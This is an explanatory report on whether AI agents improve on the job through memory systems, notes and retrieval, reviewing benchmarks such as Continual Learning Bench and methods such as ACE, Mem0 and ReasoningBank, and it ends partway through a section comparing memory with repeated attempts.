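# On-the-Job Improvement as a Leading Indicator in AI Capability Forecasting

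## What it means for an AI system to improve on the job

People get better at most jobs by doing them. How much AI systems improve this way is an open question in AI forecasting, the attempt to predict what these systems will be able to do and when.

Suppose a company hires a data engineer to answer colleagues' questions about its product database, and gives an AI agent the same job on the same day. An agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as running a database query or editing a file. The agent may well be quicker on the first day, since it needs no help with the query language. But the database is new to both, so both spend most of their early effort learning what each table holds.

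A month later, the employee has learned a lot that wasn't in any manual, such as that electronics prices are in cents while all other prices are in dollars, that one useful-looking column of ratings is badly out of date, and that a certain manager says "sales" to mean orders. Questions that took an afternoon in the first week now take ten minutes.

After a month of work, the model's parameters are the same as on the first day, so any improvement in the agent depends on the software around the model. The agent can draw on notes or records of past questions if the software saved them, but if nothing was saved, it begins its second month exactly as it began its first.

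### What can change inside an agent

A language model is a large network of connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months until the network produces useful output. The developer then deploys a frozen copy, as the Berkeley doctoral student Parth Asawa explains in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). Its weights no longer change, even when a user tells the chatbot that it did well.

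Developers have several reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. The oldest is that new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents, traces this finding to 1989, and researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from Transformer, adds that a model that updated on every user's feedback would be easy to corrupt. Hostile users could teach it racism, and well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training. Transformer also reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's warning that the results of safety tests run before deployment may no longer hold for a model that has changed since. If better methods one day solve the forgetting problem, the concerns about corruption and testing would become more pressing, because more developers would want to let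 weights change during use.

A model with fixed weights can still change its behavior, because its output depends on the text it receives. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and query results. Text outside the window has no effect on the model. A model given three customer complaints, each labeled with the right department, will usually sort a fourth in the same way. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to examples or feedback in the context window while the weights stay the same. It became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer.

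A memory system is software that works around that limit by storing text from past work and returning some of it to the model later. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides this process into three steps. Formation extracts information from the work that might be useful again, such as the discovery that electronics prices are in cents. Evolution adds the new entry to the store, which may mean merging duplicates, resolving contradictions or deleting entries of little use. Retrieval searches the store when the agent needs something and puts the matching entries into the context window. A useful fact, or a correction to a false one, can be lost at any of these steps.

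The memory system is usually part of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory and runs it as an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work. *Continual Learning Exam* puts the whole arrangement into one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness has stored, and e for the available experience, including any feedback. U is the procedure that updates θ and s, and n counts the updates. When the weights are frozen, only s changes, so improvement on the job is a property of the whole system. Two companies can deploy the same model in different harnesses and find, after a month, that one agent has improved and the other has not.

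### A definition and five cases

On-the-job improvement means better performance on later tasks because of experience with earlier ones, without a new model release. Researchers work towards it in the field of continual learning, which develops methods that let a system keep learning from a sequence of experience. Some researchers set a stricter standard, such as Asawa, who defines continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning that's stable over long horizons", which requires a system to learn from few examples and retain what it learns. An agent that improves slowly, or forgets its lessons after a while, doesn't meet that standard but has still improved on the job in the meantime.

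There is also disagreement about whether saved notes count as learning. Transformer treats learning as a change in the weights, and so concludes that a deployed model "can't actually learn from its mistakes" and can only look things up, like the man in the film *Memento* who tattoos clues on his body. That may be right about the model, but an employer pays for answers. If saved notes make the tenth answer cheaper or better than it would otherwise have been, the employer benefits wherever the lesson is stored, so the definition doesn't specify a location.

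When a vendor ships a better model, the agent's answers improve immediately because its general ability has increased, not because it has gained experience on the job. A customer who signed up that day gets the same new model as one who has used the product for a year. The distinction is less clear if the vendor trained the new model on records of customers' work, since some experience then does shape the model's weights. But that improvement still arrives through a release, on the vendor's schedule, and forecasters already follow the trend from release to release.

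An assistant that recalls a user's name is using what Hu and colleagues would call factual memory, which records knowledge about users and surroundings. They distinguish it from experiential memory, which makes an agent better at solving problems. Recalling a name does not by itself improve later work. LoCoMo, one of the better-known tests of recall, consists of questions about a long past conversation, and *Continual Learning Exam* objects that the answers don't show whether the retained knowledge improves later work. Some remembered facts do improve it. For example, an assistant that remembers that a user wants figures in euros will need fewer corrections on the next report, which is a modest form of improvement.

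Programming agents routinely write code, run a test, read the error, and change the code until the test passes. Feedback makes the fifth attempt better than the first, but all five belong to one task, so this is problem-solving through in-context learning. It would count as on-the-job improvement if the agent kept something that helped with the next task, such as a note that the tests fail unless a certain service is running.

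Measurements can conflate improvement from retrying an assignment after feedback with improvement carried over from earlier assignments. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks, each made up of five successive assignments. It compared agents that had one attempt at each assignment with agents that received a diagnosis after a failure and could revise once. The diagnosis and revision raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. This difference does not show how much earlier assignments helped with later ones, because the agents kept their stored notes in both conditions.

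Rewriting an agent's instructions after a failure comes closer to on-the-job improvement, because an earlier task leads to better performance on later ones without a new release. But the person who rewrote the instructions did the learning, by noticing the failure, working out the cause and writing the fix. This is maintenance, and someone has to repeat it for every new kind of mistake. Learning from human feedback can still count as on-the-job improvement. New employees get plenty of feedback, and *Continual Learning Exam* counts it as part of an agent's experience. If a manager says only that a report used the wrong exchange rate, and the agent records the rule and applies it the following month, the agent has improved on the job.

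A clear example of improving on the job is an agent that needs fewer queries for its tenth question about a database than for its first. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026), the paper behind Asawa's talk, tests for this with 40 questions about Amazon product data, allowing up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Correct answers score higher when the agent uses fewer queries. Question eight is about the number of verified purchases in electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and column from earlier questions can answer it after one query, while an agent starting afresh would need two or three to find them. The paper gives these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. In the talk, Asawa reports that exploratory queries do fall by about the tenth question, even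 in systems that simply keep earlier work in the context window.

The tenth question is a new task, the model is the same throughout, and the saving comes from the nine questions before it. But the tenth question might simply be easier than the first, so Asawa and colleagues also run the same system on the same questions with a reset before each one. They call the difference in score between the two runs the gain.

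### Why forecasters care

Much of the debate about the speed of AI progress concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, ran each model about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's at about four minutes. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster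 than a person.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a trend that forecasters could extrapolate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes using it in January 2026 to forecast the horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) was reporting a horizon of about one working week on a revised set of tasks, close to Cotra's 80th percentile.

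None of these numbers measures whether a model improves on the job. METR makes six independent runs of each task, and the agent carries nothing it learned from one run to the next. The people who supplied the human times were newcomers too. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and to expect less of the model when comparing it with someone who already knows the project. A side experiment by Kwa and colleagues suggests how much less. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues, and the AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. Maintainers may differ from contractors in more than familiarity with the code, so the whole gap need not come from experience.

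Long tasks require some learning along the way. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. A time horizon of a week is therefore some evidence that models adapt within a task, but it doesn't show that they carry what they learn to the next one. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a month of unrelated questions about a database is a series of short tasks, even if a person would learn a lot from answering them.

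Most other benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models) reset the system in the same way. Removing the reset would not help much, because their designers chose largely unrelated problems. Asawa gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition in which solving the first problem hardly prepares a contestant for the second.

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome forecasters want to predict. Building permits, for example, rise months before the new houses are finished, and few builders apply for one without intending to build. A good indicator needs both the lead time and a dependable link to the outcome. On-the-job improvement is a candidate because laboratory tests could detect it well before companies reorganized work around it. The link is disputed because it depends on how much of an experienced employee's value comes from time on the job, and on whether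 AI systems could supply that value another way. Tests with resets cannot settle this, because an agent that retained nothing from a year of work could still rank first on all of them, and one that halved its query count in a week would score the same before and after.

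## How to tell learning from ability

A high or rising score on a task stream (an ordered series of related tasks) does not prove that an agent has learned anything, although tracking that score is the obvious way to look for on-the-job improvement.

A model's high score on a task may come from ability it had before it started. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, had several models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, 10 or 30 times in a row. It encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they were better at the game from the start. Their scores showed no upward trend over 30 games.

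Scores can also rise because later tasks are easier or because of chance. When researchers plot an agent's best result so far over many attempts, the line can never fall. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared the effects of experience and repeated tries by giving Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours for each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1, so accumulated experience added 6.9 points beyond what repeated tries achieved. This experience was within a single task, so it is not yet on-the-job improvement, but the same kind of comparison works across tasks.

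### Two runs of the same system

Measuring the gain avoids these problems. The gain is the difference in score between a stateful run, in which the system keeps its experience from task to task, and a stateless run, in which researchers reset it before each task. The tenth question is equally hard in both runs and the model is equally able, so apart from chance, any difference in score on that question comes from the system's experience with the first nine. The gains on all the questions add up to the gain for the stream.

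Gains over a stateless agent measure different things depending on what the reset removes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on sequences of AI research tasks, gives the stateless agent a new session and an empty workspace for each task, and keeps the model, time limit and scoring the same. The other agent can therefore gain from material that stayed in its session as well as from anything useful it stored and found again. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), both agents start each task with a fresh conversation, and the stateless one also loses its saved notes, skills and searchable history. An agent can gain there only if it stored something useful and found it again.

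Resets also have to prevent agents from looking up answers. *AhaBench* (2026) uses the same seven stories in different orders and languages, so it requires a full reset between sequences. Otherwise, an agent could keep its records from one sequence and look up the solutions in the next.

Even a careful comparison doesn't show why experience helped. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a stateful agent may have old conversations, files and notes, as well as more text in its context window and more computation per task. The survey recommends further control runs, including one that compares the memory system with an agent that has the full history in its context window. If the memory system does better, its advantage must come from selecting or organizing the material, since both had the same history available. Another control gives the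 stateless agent the same amount of computation. This control matters to forecasters too, because an agent that does better only by thinking longer about each task hasn't improved through experience.

### Normalized gain

Gains on different streams come in different units, such as database queries or poker chips. To average them, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the room for improvement that the stateless run left:

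normalized gain = (mean stateful score − mean stateless score) / (maximum score − mean stateless score)

The measure has a precedent in physics teaching, in a 1998 survey of about six thousand students on introductory courses.

Suppose the maximum score is 1, and one agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, for a normalized gain of 0.25. A second agent goes from 0.80 to 0.85, gaining 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, so its normalized gain is also 0.25. But the first agent gained three times as many points, and it still scores lower with experience than the second does without it. An employer would pick the second agent, while a researcher looking for good learning methods might be more interested in the first.

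The second agent's figure is also more sensitive to chance. If luck had raised both stateless averages by 0.02, the correct normalized gains would be 0.27 for the first agent and 0.32 for the second. If a stateless agent scores the maximum, the normalized gain is undefined because its denominator is zero.

Some papers report normalized reward, which is easy to confuse with normalized gain. Normalized reward compares a system's score with a fixed reference instead of the system's own stateless run, so a strong model can do well on it without learning. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) reports only normalized reward and notes that normalized gain would have needed a separate stateless evaluation. Asawa and colleagues report both and use GPT-5.4's stateless score as the fixed reference.

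### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. It has 301 tasks in six streams, each from a different field.

| Stream | Tasks | What an agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Growth rates and price effects at three furniture stores | Accurate five-year forecasts |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Where code and tests are in two open-source projects | Fixing a bug in few steps |
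| Cohort Studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival, across five studies of a fictional disease | Better survival estimates than a simple average |
| Database Exploration | 40 | Table layout and quirks of the data | Correct answers after few queries |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels have a transmitter, including silent ones | A report that matches the true channels |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | Chips won |

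A stream had to meet three conditions. One was headroom, meaning that any system should start well below the maximum score and that the knowledge it lacks should be specific to the stream. Otherwise a more capable model could score higher without learning anything on the job. The radio stream comes close to this ideal. A single scan doesn't show transmitters that happen to be silent, so an agent needs earlier scans to report them. In the stateless run, all twelve systems that Asawa and colleagues tested averaged 0.22 out of 1, whichever model they used.

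The tasks must also share a hidden structure that the agent can discover in one task and use in another. The environment must supply evidence to learn from, such as an error message, a failed test or an opponent's cards at the end of a hand. Two or three specialists then reviewed each stream to judge whether it was realistic and whether experience should help. Each specialist spent about two hours per round.

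The database stream, for example, covers 150,000 products in three groups (electronics, office products and musical instruments), each with its own quirks. Electronics has no table of product attributes and musical instruments has no table of categories, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. An agent has to learn these differences from its own queries and from feedback on its answers.

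After question 20, a migration reorganizes the database and makes some of the earlier lessons wrong. The agent knows about the migration but has to work out what changed. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column while the old column remains, so an agent that relies on what it learned before will get an outdated price and no error message. Reviews of musical instruments now have separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates are missing. Facts about the parts that didn't change are still useful, so an agent that threw away all its notes would also hurt its performance.

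### What the first systems gained

The original evaluation covered twelve systems, which combined five models with six ways of keeping experience. The simplest way is to leave the full history of earlier tasks in the context window. In the others, the model maintains a notepad, uses Mem0 (which retrieves stored facts) or ACE (which keeps a running playbook), or runs in the Claude Code or Codex harness. Each system went through every stream five times, except Codex, which went through most streams only once. The models were current in spring 2026, and newer generations have since replaced them.

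| System | Model | Normalized gain (%) | Normalized reward (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
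| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

All twelve systems gained something on average, and the best closed about a quarter of the distance to the maximum. The 95% intervals of the top five overlap, so their order means little. In late November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, with the top two tied at 24.1%. ACE's poor result is more certain, because its interval lies well below that of Mem0 with the same model. ACE also cost more than any other system.

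The poker stream shows why the stateless run is necessary. With its full history, Sonnet 4.6 won 340 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands, while GPT-5.4 won 96. With a reset before every hand, Sonnet still won 317 and GPT-5.4 won 134. About three quarters of Sonnet's lead therefore came from playing better poker to begin with, not from learning its opponents' habits. Most of the rest arose because GPT-5.4 did worse with its history than without it.

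Gain can be just as misleading without the score. On Cohort Studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems and the lowest score. Its stateless run had gone so badly that it could improve a lot and still do worse than a simple average. Asawa accepts this objection in the Snorkel AI talk and recommends looking at gain, reward and cost together.

The gains behind these averages also vary widely between streams. For Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, the published totals imply a normalized gain of 71% on Sales Prediction, between 23% and 25% on the database, radio and programming streams, 7% on Cohort Studies and 3% on poker. Because each stream counts equally, the 12 sales tasks account for nearly half of the system's average gain. Without them, the average would be about 16%.

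Some of the sales gain may require little insight. The agent sees only one store's figures for the past year, and older exports disappear, but in the stateful run, files in its workspace carry over between tasks. An agent that saves each year's data soon has several years to work from, while the stateless agent always has one. This still counts as on-the-job improvement, since an employee who kept old spreadsheets would also forecast better, but it is a different achievement from working out how an opponent plays.

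The systems learned least on Cohort Studies, where seven of the twelve did worse with experience than without it. In this task, the agent has to combine five studies that use different variable names and draw on different kinds of patients, and it never sees its score. Asawa and colleagues think correlations within single studies misled the systems. On poker, five systems did worse with experience. On the programming stream, Sonnet's total gain was clearly positive, but its stateful and stateless curves overlap for much of the stream, and four other systems did worse with experience.

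### Retention and adaptation

An agent can improve by keeping earlier lessons useful after conditions change (retention) or by taking in new information quickly (adaptation). Asawa and colleagues call these stability and plasticity.

They measure the two by dividing each stream into stages, such as the questions before and after the database migration. On the first task of a stage, an agent has only its earlier experience to go on, so any gain there counts as retention. On the remaining tasks it has had some experience of the new conditions, and gains count as adaptation. Each part is

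share of tasks × (mean stateful − mean stateless on those tasks) / (maximum − mean stateless on the whole stream)

and the two parts add up to the normalized gain. Either can be negative. An agent that applied outdated lessons right after the migration, then recovered, would have negative retention and positive adaptation.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad showed the most retention but adapted less well than some others. Full history and Claude Code adapted best. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both showed almost no retention, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

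These results rest on very few observations. The six streams have 20 stages in total, each with one first task. Six of those tasks open a stream, when the agent has no experience to retain, so only 14 per run can show what it retains after conditions change. The formula also gives retention a small share of the total, since first tasks make up only 2 of the 40 database questions and 3 of the 90 radio scans. A low retention figure therefore doesn't by itself mean that an agent forgot much.

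*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a more direct measure. Researchers would test a skill soon after the agent acquires it, then again after a delay and some unrelated or conflicting work, and compare each result with a stateless run. If the agent's gain over the stateless run was 0.20 at first and 0.15 later, it retained three quarters of the gain. If there was no gain at first, the agent had failed to learn and had nothing to retain. For adaptation, the survey suggests counting how many tasks an agent needs to recover after a change, and checking whether it damages knowledge that was still correct.

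### Limits of the evidence

The streams have 12 to 120 tasks, while an employee may handle thousands over several years. Short streams probably favor keeping the full history, since most of it fits in the context window. AI Engineer's *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a write-up of another talk by Asawa, acknowledges that the streams may be too short to expose the limits of that approach. None of the twelve systems updates its weights, so the results don't show how well a system that does would perform.

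The intervals around the gains are wide, and they are calculated as if the stateless score were exact. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateful system five times but each stateless system only once, on the grounds that task order can't affect a system that resets. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the stateless score can also vary between runs.

The measured gain also depends on which stateless run is used for comparison. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) used the same six streams but compared every memory method with one shared stateless score for each model. Mem0 with GPT-5.4 had a normalized gain of 14.0%, against 20.2% in the original. On five of the six streams, the paper's scores for Mem0 with its memory intact match the original ones, so about two thirds of the drop comes from the change of baseline. The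 rest comes from Cohort Studies, where the scores differ. Mem0 with resets had done worse than plain GPT-5.4 on several streams, either by chance or because the memory software hurts performance when it has nothing to retrieve. A company deciding whether to install a memory system would want the comparison with the plain model.

Task order is a further complication. Asawa and colleagues shuffled tasks within stages where they could, which reduces the influence of any one sequence, but each agent still worked through one kind of job at a time. Most employees switch between several. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues mixed the six streams and added 97 customer service conversations from a bank. With all tasks in one shared history, three of four models scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher (out of 1) than with resets, and Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower.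 When the software sorted tasks into separate histories by type, all four scored 0.12 to 0.24 higher than with the shared history. The original streams didn't need this sorting because each contained only one kind of job.

Another problem is that even a perfect learner couldn't reach some of the maximum scores. The radio stream compares every report with all 13 channels, although only five are regularly active during the first 30 scans. A perfect score on the programming stream requires fixing every bug in a single step, and on the database stream it requires answering every question, including the first, without any exploratory queries. A normalized gain of 25% is therefore more than a quarter of what an ideal learner could have gained, but nobody knows how much more. Comparisons between systems on the same streams are less affected, because the maximum is the same for all of them. Snorkel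 AI is working on human results for some of the streams, which would show how close to the maximum a person can get.

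## Where experience is kept: context, notes, retrieved records and weights

All twelve systems in Continual Learning Bench kept their experience as text or files, and the simplest method, leaving the full history in the context window, did as well as any other. That works as long as the history fits, but an agent with months of experience needs to keep what it has learned somewhere else, such as in its own notes, a searchable store of past work, or the model's weights.

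### The full history

The harness adds each question, query, result and answer to a running record and sends the whole record to the model with the next task. Nobody has to decide what is worth keeping, so an odd result from question 4 that looked unimportant at the time is still there if question 30 shows it was a clue.

When experience is kept in context, the model rereads all of it with each request. If each question adds 1,000 tokens and the harness makes one request per question, the model reads 1,000 tokens for the first question, 2,000 for the second, and 820,000 in total over 40 questions. Over 400 questions it reads about 80 million, nearly a hundred times as many tokens for ten times as many questions.

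Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, measured the trade-off between accuracy and speed on LoCoMo, which tests only recall and whose ten conversations average about 26,000 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini answered 72.9% of the questions correctly with the whole conversation in its window, and 66.9% with Mem0, a memory system that supplies only selected facts. But a typical answer took 9.9 seconds with the whole conversation and 0.7 seconds with Mem0. The accuracy result is easier to believe because Chhikara and colleagues developed Mem0, which scored lower.

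Caching can reduce the expense. Model providers save the processed form of text that repeats from one request to the next, which works well when a history grows only at the end. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens for an agent with long notes came from such a cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%.

Caching does not enlarge the context window or remove irrelevant material, which can hide the useful parts of a long history. When the window fills up, harnesses usually resort to compaction. The model writes a summary of the history so far, and the software replaces the history with that summary. The model has to choose what to keep without knowing what the later tasks will be.

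Zhang and colleagues recorded a case of such a rewrite going badly while running Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its whole file of notes after each task. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored without notes. This is a single case, and it involved notes rather than a conversation. But compaction relies on the same operation, and once the software has discarded the original text, the agent cannot recover what the summary left out.

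### Notes and playbooks

Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, avoids the problem by never letting a model rewrite all the notes at once. The agent's notes are a list of short entries, called a playbook. Each entry contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent.

One model plays three roles under different instructions. As the Generator, it attempts a task with the playbook in its context window and marks the entries that were useful or misleading. As the Reflector, it reads the record of the attempt, including any error messages, and works out what went right or wrong. As the Curator, it turns those lessons into new entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Writing each lesson takes extra model calls, and because the whole playbook goes back into the context window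 for the next task, each lesson also adds a few tokens to every later attempt.

The main test used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email, which the agent operates by writing code. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, an agent without a playbook averaged 42.4% across four measures of success. An agent that started with an empty playbook and filled it during the test averaged 56.1%. It attempted each task before learning anything from it, so the gain came from earlier tasks and counts as on-the-job improvement. The paper's headline figure of 59.5% includes a warm-up on separate training tasks. The share of completed tasks rose more on the harder half of the test (from 41.5% to 61.4%) than on the easier half (from 63.7% to 67.9%).

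The agent never saw the correct answers, but in programming work it didn't need them, because code that fails usually produces an error message. Results were more mixed on two financial tests. In one, the model sorts terms from company filings into 139 categories. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the Reflector saw the right answer after each question, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. Nothing indicates that a category is wrong, so the Reflector can write down a bad lesson as readily as a good one. On the other test, which involves calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without answers. A lot of office work may be more like sorting filings than debugging code.

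Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones, because a model can pick out what matters when the task arrives. They allow for exceptions, such as puzzles that one rule solves. However, *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which used ACE as a comparison, reports that ACE's released software only adds entries and doesn't prune them effectively, so the playbook grows quickly. Its experiments had to cap the playbook at 100 entries. This growth may help explain ACE's high cost in Continual Learning Bench.

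One advantage of a playbook over a change to the weights is that a person can read it, find entries that are outdated or contain private data, and delete them.

### Retrieved records

A retrieval system searches its store using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for the new task, compares it with those of the stored entries and returns the closest matches. The agent reads only these matches, so it has little to read however large the store becomes. But it doesn't get entries that the search misses, and similar wording doesn't guarantee that an old case is relevant.

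Systems differ most in what they store. Mem0 stores facts. After each exchange between a user and an assistant, a model reads the exchange, the ten previous messages and a summary of the whole conversation, and extracts facts that might matter later. For each new fact, the software retrieves the ten most similar stored facts, and the model chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. If a user who said she was vegetarian mentions that she now eats fish, the old entry should change. To answer a LoCoMo question, the model reads about 1,800 tokens of stored facts instead of 26,000 tokens of conversation.

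Reported LoCoMo scores are much higher for later systems. *Memanto* (2026) reports 87.1% for its own system and 66.9% for Mem0. But the new system ran on Gemini 3, while the Mem0 figure is from the original tests with GPT-4o-mini, so an unknown part of the difference comes from the better model.

Good recall may not help with new work. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) turned ten existing test sets into streams of tasks and told the agent after each task whether it had succeeded. In four simulated environments, which include household chores and science experiments described in text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 50% of tasks with Mem0 and 49% with a plain history. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 31% and 30%. Mem0 did much better in Continual Learning Bench, possibly because many of those tasks depend on reusable facts, such as which column holds the price, while chores depend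 more on knowing a procedure.

Wei and colleagues therefore also tested a simple system, ExpRAG, that stores whole cases. Each entry contains the task, what the agent did and whether it worked, and the agent sees the most similar past cases before it starts. With this system, Claude completed 63% of tasks and Gemini 46%. A more elaborate version, ReMem, lets the agent stop during a task to prune and reorganize its memory. With ReMem, Claude completed 78% and Gemini 50%.

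Not all of that is due to experience. Claude completed 57% of the tasks with ReAct, a standard method that alternates between reasoning and acting and carries nothing over from earlier tasks. Measured against ReAct instead of the plain history, ExpRAG's advantage with Claude shrinks from 14 points to 6, and ReMem's from 29 to 21. Gemini completed only 32% with ReAct, so the choice of baseline matters little for that model.

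ReMem helped most on test sets whose tasks resembled one another. The correlation between its improvement and task similarity was 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. It helped little on competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions.

Showing an agent its past cases also carries a risk, because some of those cases are failures. When Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts alongside successful ones, Gemini's success rate on household chores with ExpRAG fell from 59% to 25%. Their results show this weakness mainly in the simpler methods that replay whole cases, though they attribute it to the simpler methods in general. Mem0's scores hardly changed, and ReMem's fell somewhat with Gemini but held up with Claude.

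*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an agent to learn from its failures as well as its successes. After each attempt, a model reads the record and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the right answer. It then writes short lessons, drawing out the strategy that worked if it judges the attempt a success, or a warning if it judges it a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. For example, an agent that missed a customer's oldest order because it read only the first page of results might store the advice to look for further pages. The software stores the lessons without merging them, and for each new task it adds the closest matches to the agent's instructions.

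Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, which the agent received one after another. With memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, and its average number of steps per task fell from 9.7 to 8.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate rose by 7.2 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, Flash improved by 4.6 points and Pro by 3.4. These gains all came on later tasks, so they reflect improvement rather than recall.

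On the shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone brought Gemini 2.5 Flash to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures brought it to 49.7%. The judge was right only about 73% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% led to similar results. One explanation is that a lesson from a misjudged attempt can still contain sensible advice, whereas an agent shown the failed attempt itself may copy it.

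A store that only grows may eventually hurt performance. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) built up ReasoningBank's store from up to 200 earlier tasks and tested it on new ones at several points as it grew. The score rose at first and then declined.

### Memory compared with extra attempts

Writing, storing and rereading lessons all take computation. A company could spend that computation on the current task instead, for example by letting the agent try five times and keeping the best result. If that worked as well, the company could make up for an agent's inability to learn from experience by buying more computation, which would become easier as computation gets cheaper. *EdgeBench* found that one long run beat several short ones within a single task, but the question here is whether experience from other tasks also beats repeated attempts.

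Ouyang and colleagues compared memory with extra attempts on the shopping tasks. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% with one attempt and 42.2% with the best of five. With ReasoningBank, it scored 49.7% with one attempt, so memory helped more than four extra attempts. Combining memory with five attempts raised the score further, to 55.1%.

Pu and colleagues tested the same thing with a different kind of memory. When an agent makes a mistake on a practice task, their system proposes up to four small changes, such as replacing "over 18" with "18 or over" in a database query. It tests each change with an automatic checker, starting from the same situation. If a change improves the result, the system stores the correction with the conditions under which it applies. On later tasks, a small trained program called the selector offers the model either one stored correction or nothing. The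 store and the selector stay fixed during the final test, so the agent uses earlier experience but learns nothing new.

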